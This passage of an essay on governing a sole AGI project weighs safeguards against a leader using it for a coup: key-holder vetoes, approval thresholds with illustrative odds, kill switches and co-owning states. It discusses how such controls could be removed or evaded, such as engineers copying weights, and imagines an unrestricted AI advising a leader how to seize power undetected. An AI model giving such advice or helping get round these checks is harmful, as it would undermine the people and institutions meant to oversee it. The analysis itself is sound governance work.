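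This design comes closest to enforcing itself, because it doesn't need a court to act. The other founders would have to notice the takeover quickly, act together, and prefer stopping the project to giving in. They would also have to act before American engineers disabled the switches or copied the weights. Their leverage over chips would shrink if AGI helped the United States build its own supply chain, so the arrangement may weaken over time, as the stakes rise.

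This design would also do little to protect people outside the group. Nine governments that each prevented the others from taking over could still agree to use the AI against their own citizens or other countries. Forethought favours democracies partly because it thinks their leaders are less likely to want this. But that protection would come from voters and courts in the member countries, which are outside enforcers.

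### What a veto costs in an emergency

One objection to all these vetoes is that a project may have to act within hours. Requiring more approvals makes it harder for a leader to misuse the project but also makes a legitimate request more likely to fail. Suppose there are nine key-holders who act independently of one another. Each has a 20% chance of having secretly sided with the leader and, separately, a 20% chance of being unreachable or refusing in a real emergency. These numbers are invented.

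| Approvals needed | Chance that the leader has enough allies | Chance that a genuine emergency request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% |

The key-holders' independence from one another matters as much as it did for the two strong links in Sandia's bombs. If one president chose all nine key-holders for their loyalty, the chance that he had enough allies among them could be 20% or higher, whatever the threshold.

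Designers also need to decide whether a supermajority is required to allow an action or to stop it. In Forethought's plan, six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the weights, so four can block it. In Bostrom's example, the data centres stop only if two thirds of the countries withhold their messages. With nine countries, four could keep them running against the wishes of the other five. Bostrom's version protects investors from obstruction, but Forethought's does more to restrain the project.

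One partial answer to the objection is to make stopping easy and starting hard. The usual emergency response to a model behaving dangerously is to switch it off, and in Hastings-Woodhouse's design one engineer can do that. She accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, and would require senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. An alternative is to make staff request a pause and wait for a review, but she worries that this might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes. A kill switch that one country could use alone could also be abused, since that country could threaten to stop the project unless the others gave it what it wanted.

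In some emergencies, the AI would need to keep working, for example to defend hospitals against a foreign cyberattack. The key-holders could approve limited defensive uses in advance, with permission expiring after a few days. Leaders would then have a reason to exaggerate emergencies, and key-holders should expect warnings like the one Dick Cheney gave James Comey in 2004.

Delay would also hurt a sole developer less than it hurts companies in a race. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set strict conditions for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would gain from them. Even if a foreign project were close behind, a veto lasting a few days would rarely decide the race.

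### Acting while outsiders still have power

Few of these designs remove the need for an enforcer. Training only models with guardrails does so to some extent, and so would an AI that reliably refused unlawful orders, because the leader would lack the means to do harm. Boards, key-holders and co-owning states are enforcers that are closer to the project. Unlike a distant court, they can cut off something the project needs, but a leader can also bribe, replace or outwit them. Model specs, contracts and treaties are commitments that need either a physical lock or somebody with the power to enforce them.

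In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. One is that a government can't change the terms of a contract with an AI company by itself. This is a good argument if the company is separate from the government and courts enforce contracts, but it fails in a state project, where the government would be both customer and supplier.

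Safeguards that a determined leader could remove can still prevent some attempts to seize power, because many leaders may be opportunists. Forethought imagines a leader who has no plan to seize power until an unrestricted AI advises him that this is the best way to achieve his aims and shows him how to do it without getting caught. If he never has access to such a system, he may never try. Safeguards would do much less against a leader who already wanted power and had time to prepare.

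Forethought also argues that safeguards will last longer if they interfere little with work, because a leader will find it harder to justify removing them. For example, logging every use of a model slows work down slightly, while requiring nine signatures for each experiment would give engineers good reason to complain. A veto is therefore best limited to a few large decisions, such as whether to start the biggest training runs.

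Because nobody yet knows who will control the most capable AI, a company's chief executive, a president and opposition leaders all have some reason to accept limits that would also bind their rivals. Whoever gets clearly ahead will have much less reason to agree. Forethought wants the safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, but some will take years to build. Bostrom favours ordinary company law partly because it already exists, whereas a treaty would take a long time to negotiate and special chips might take several years to develop. Most of the safeguards that could hold without a court are slow to put in place, so work on them would have to begin well before anyone was sure they were necessary.
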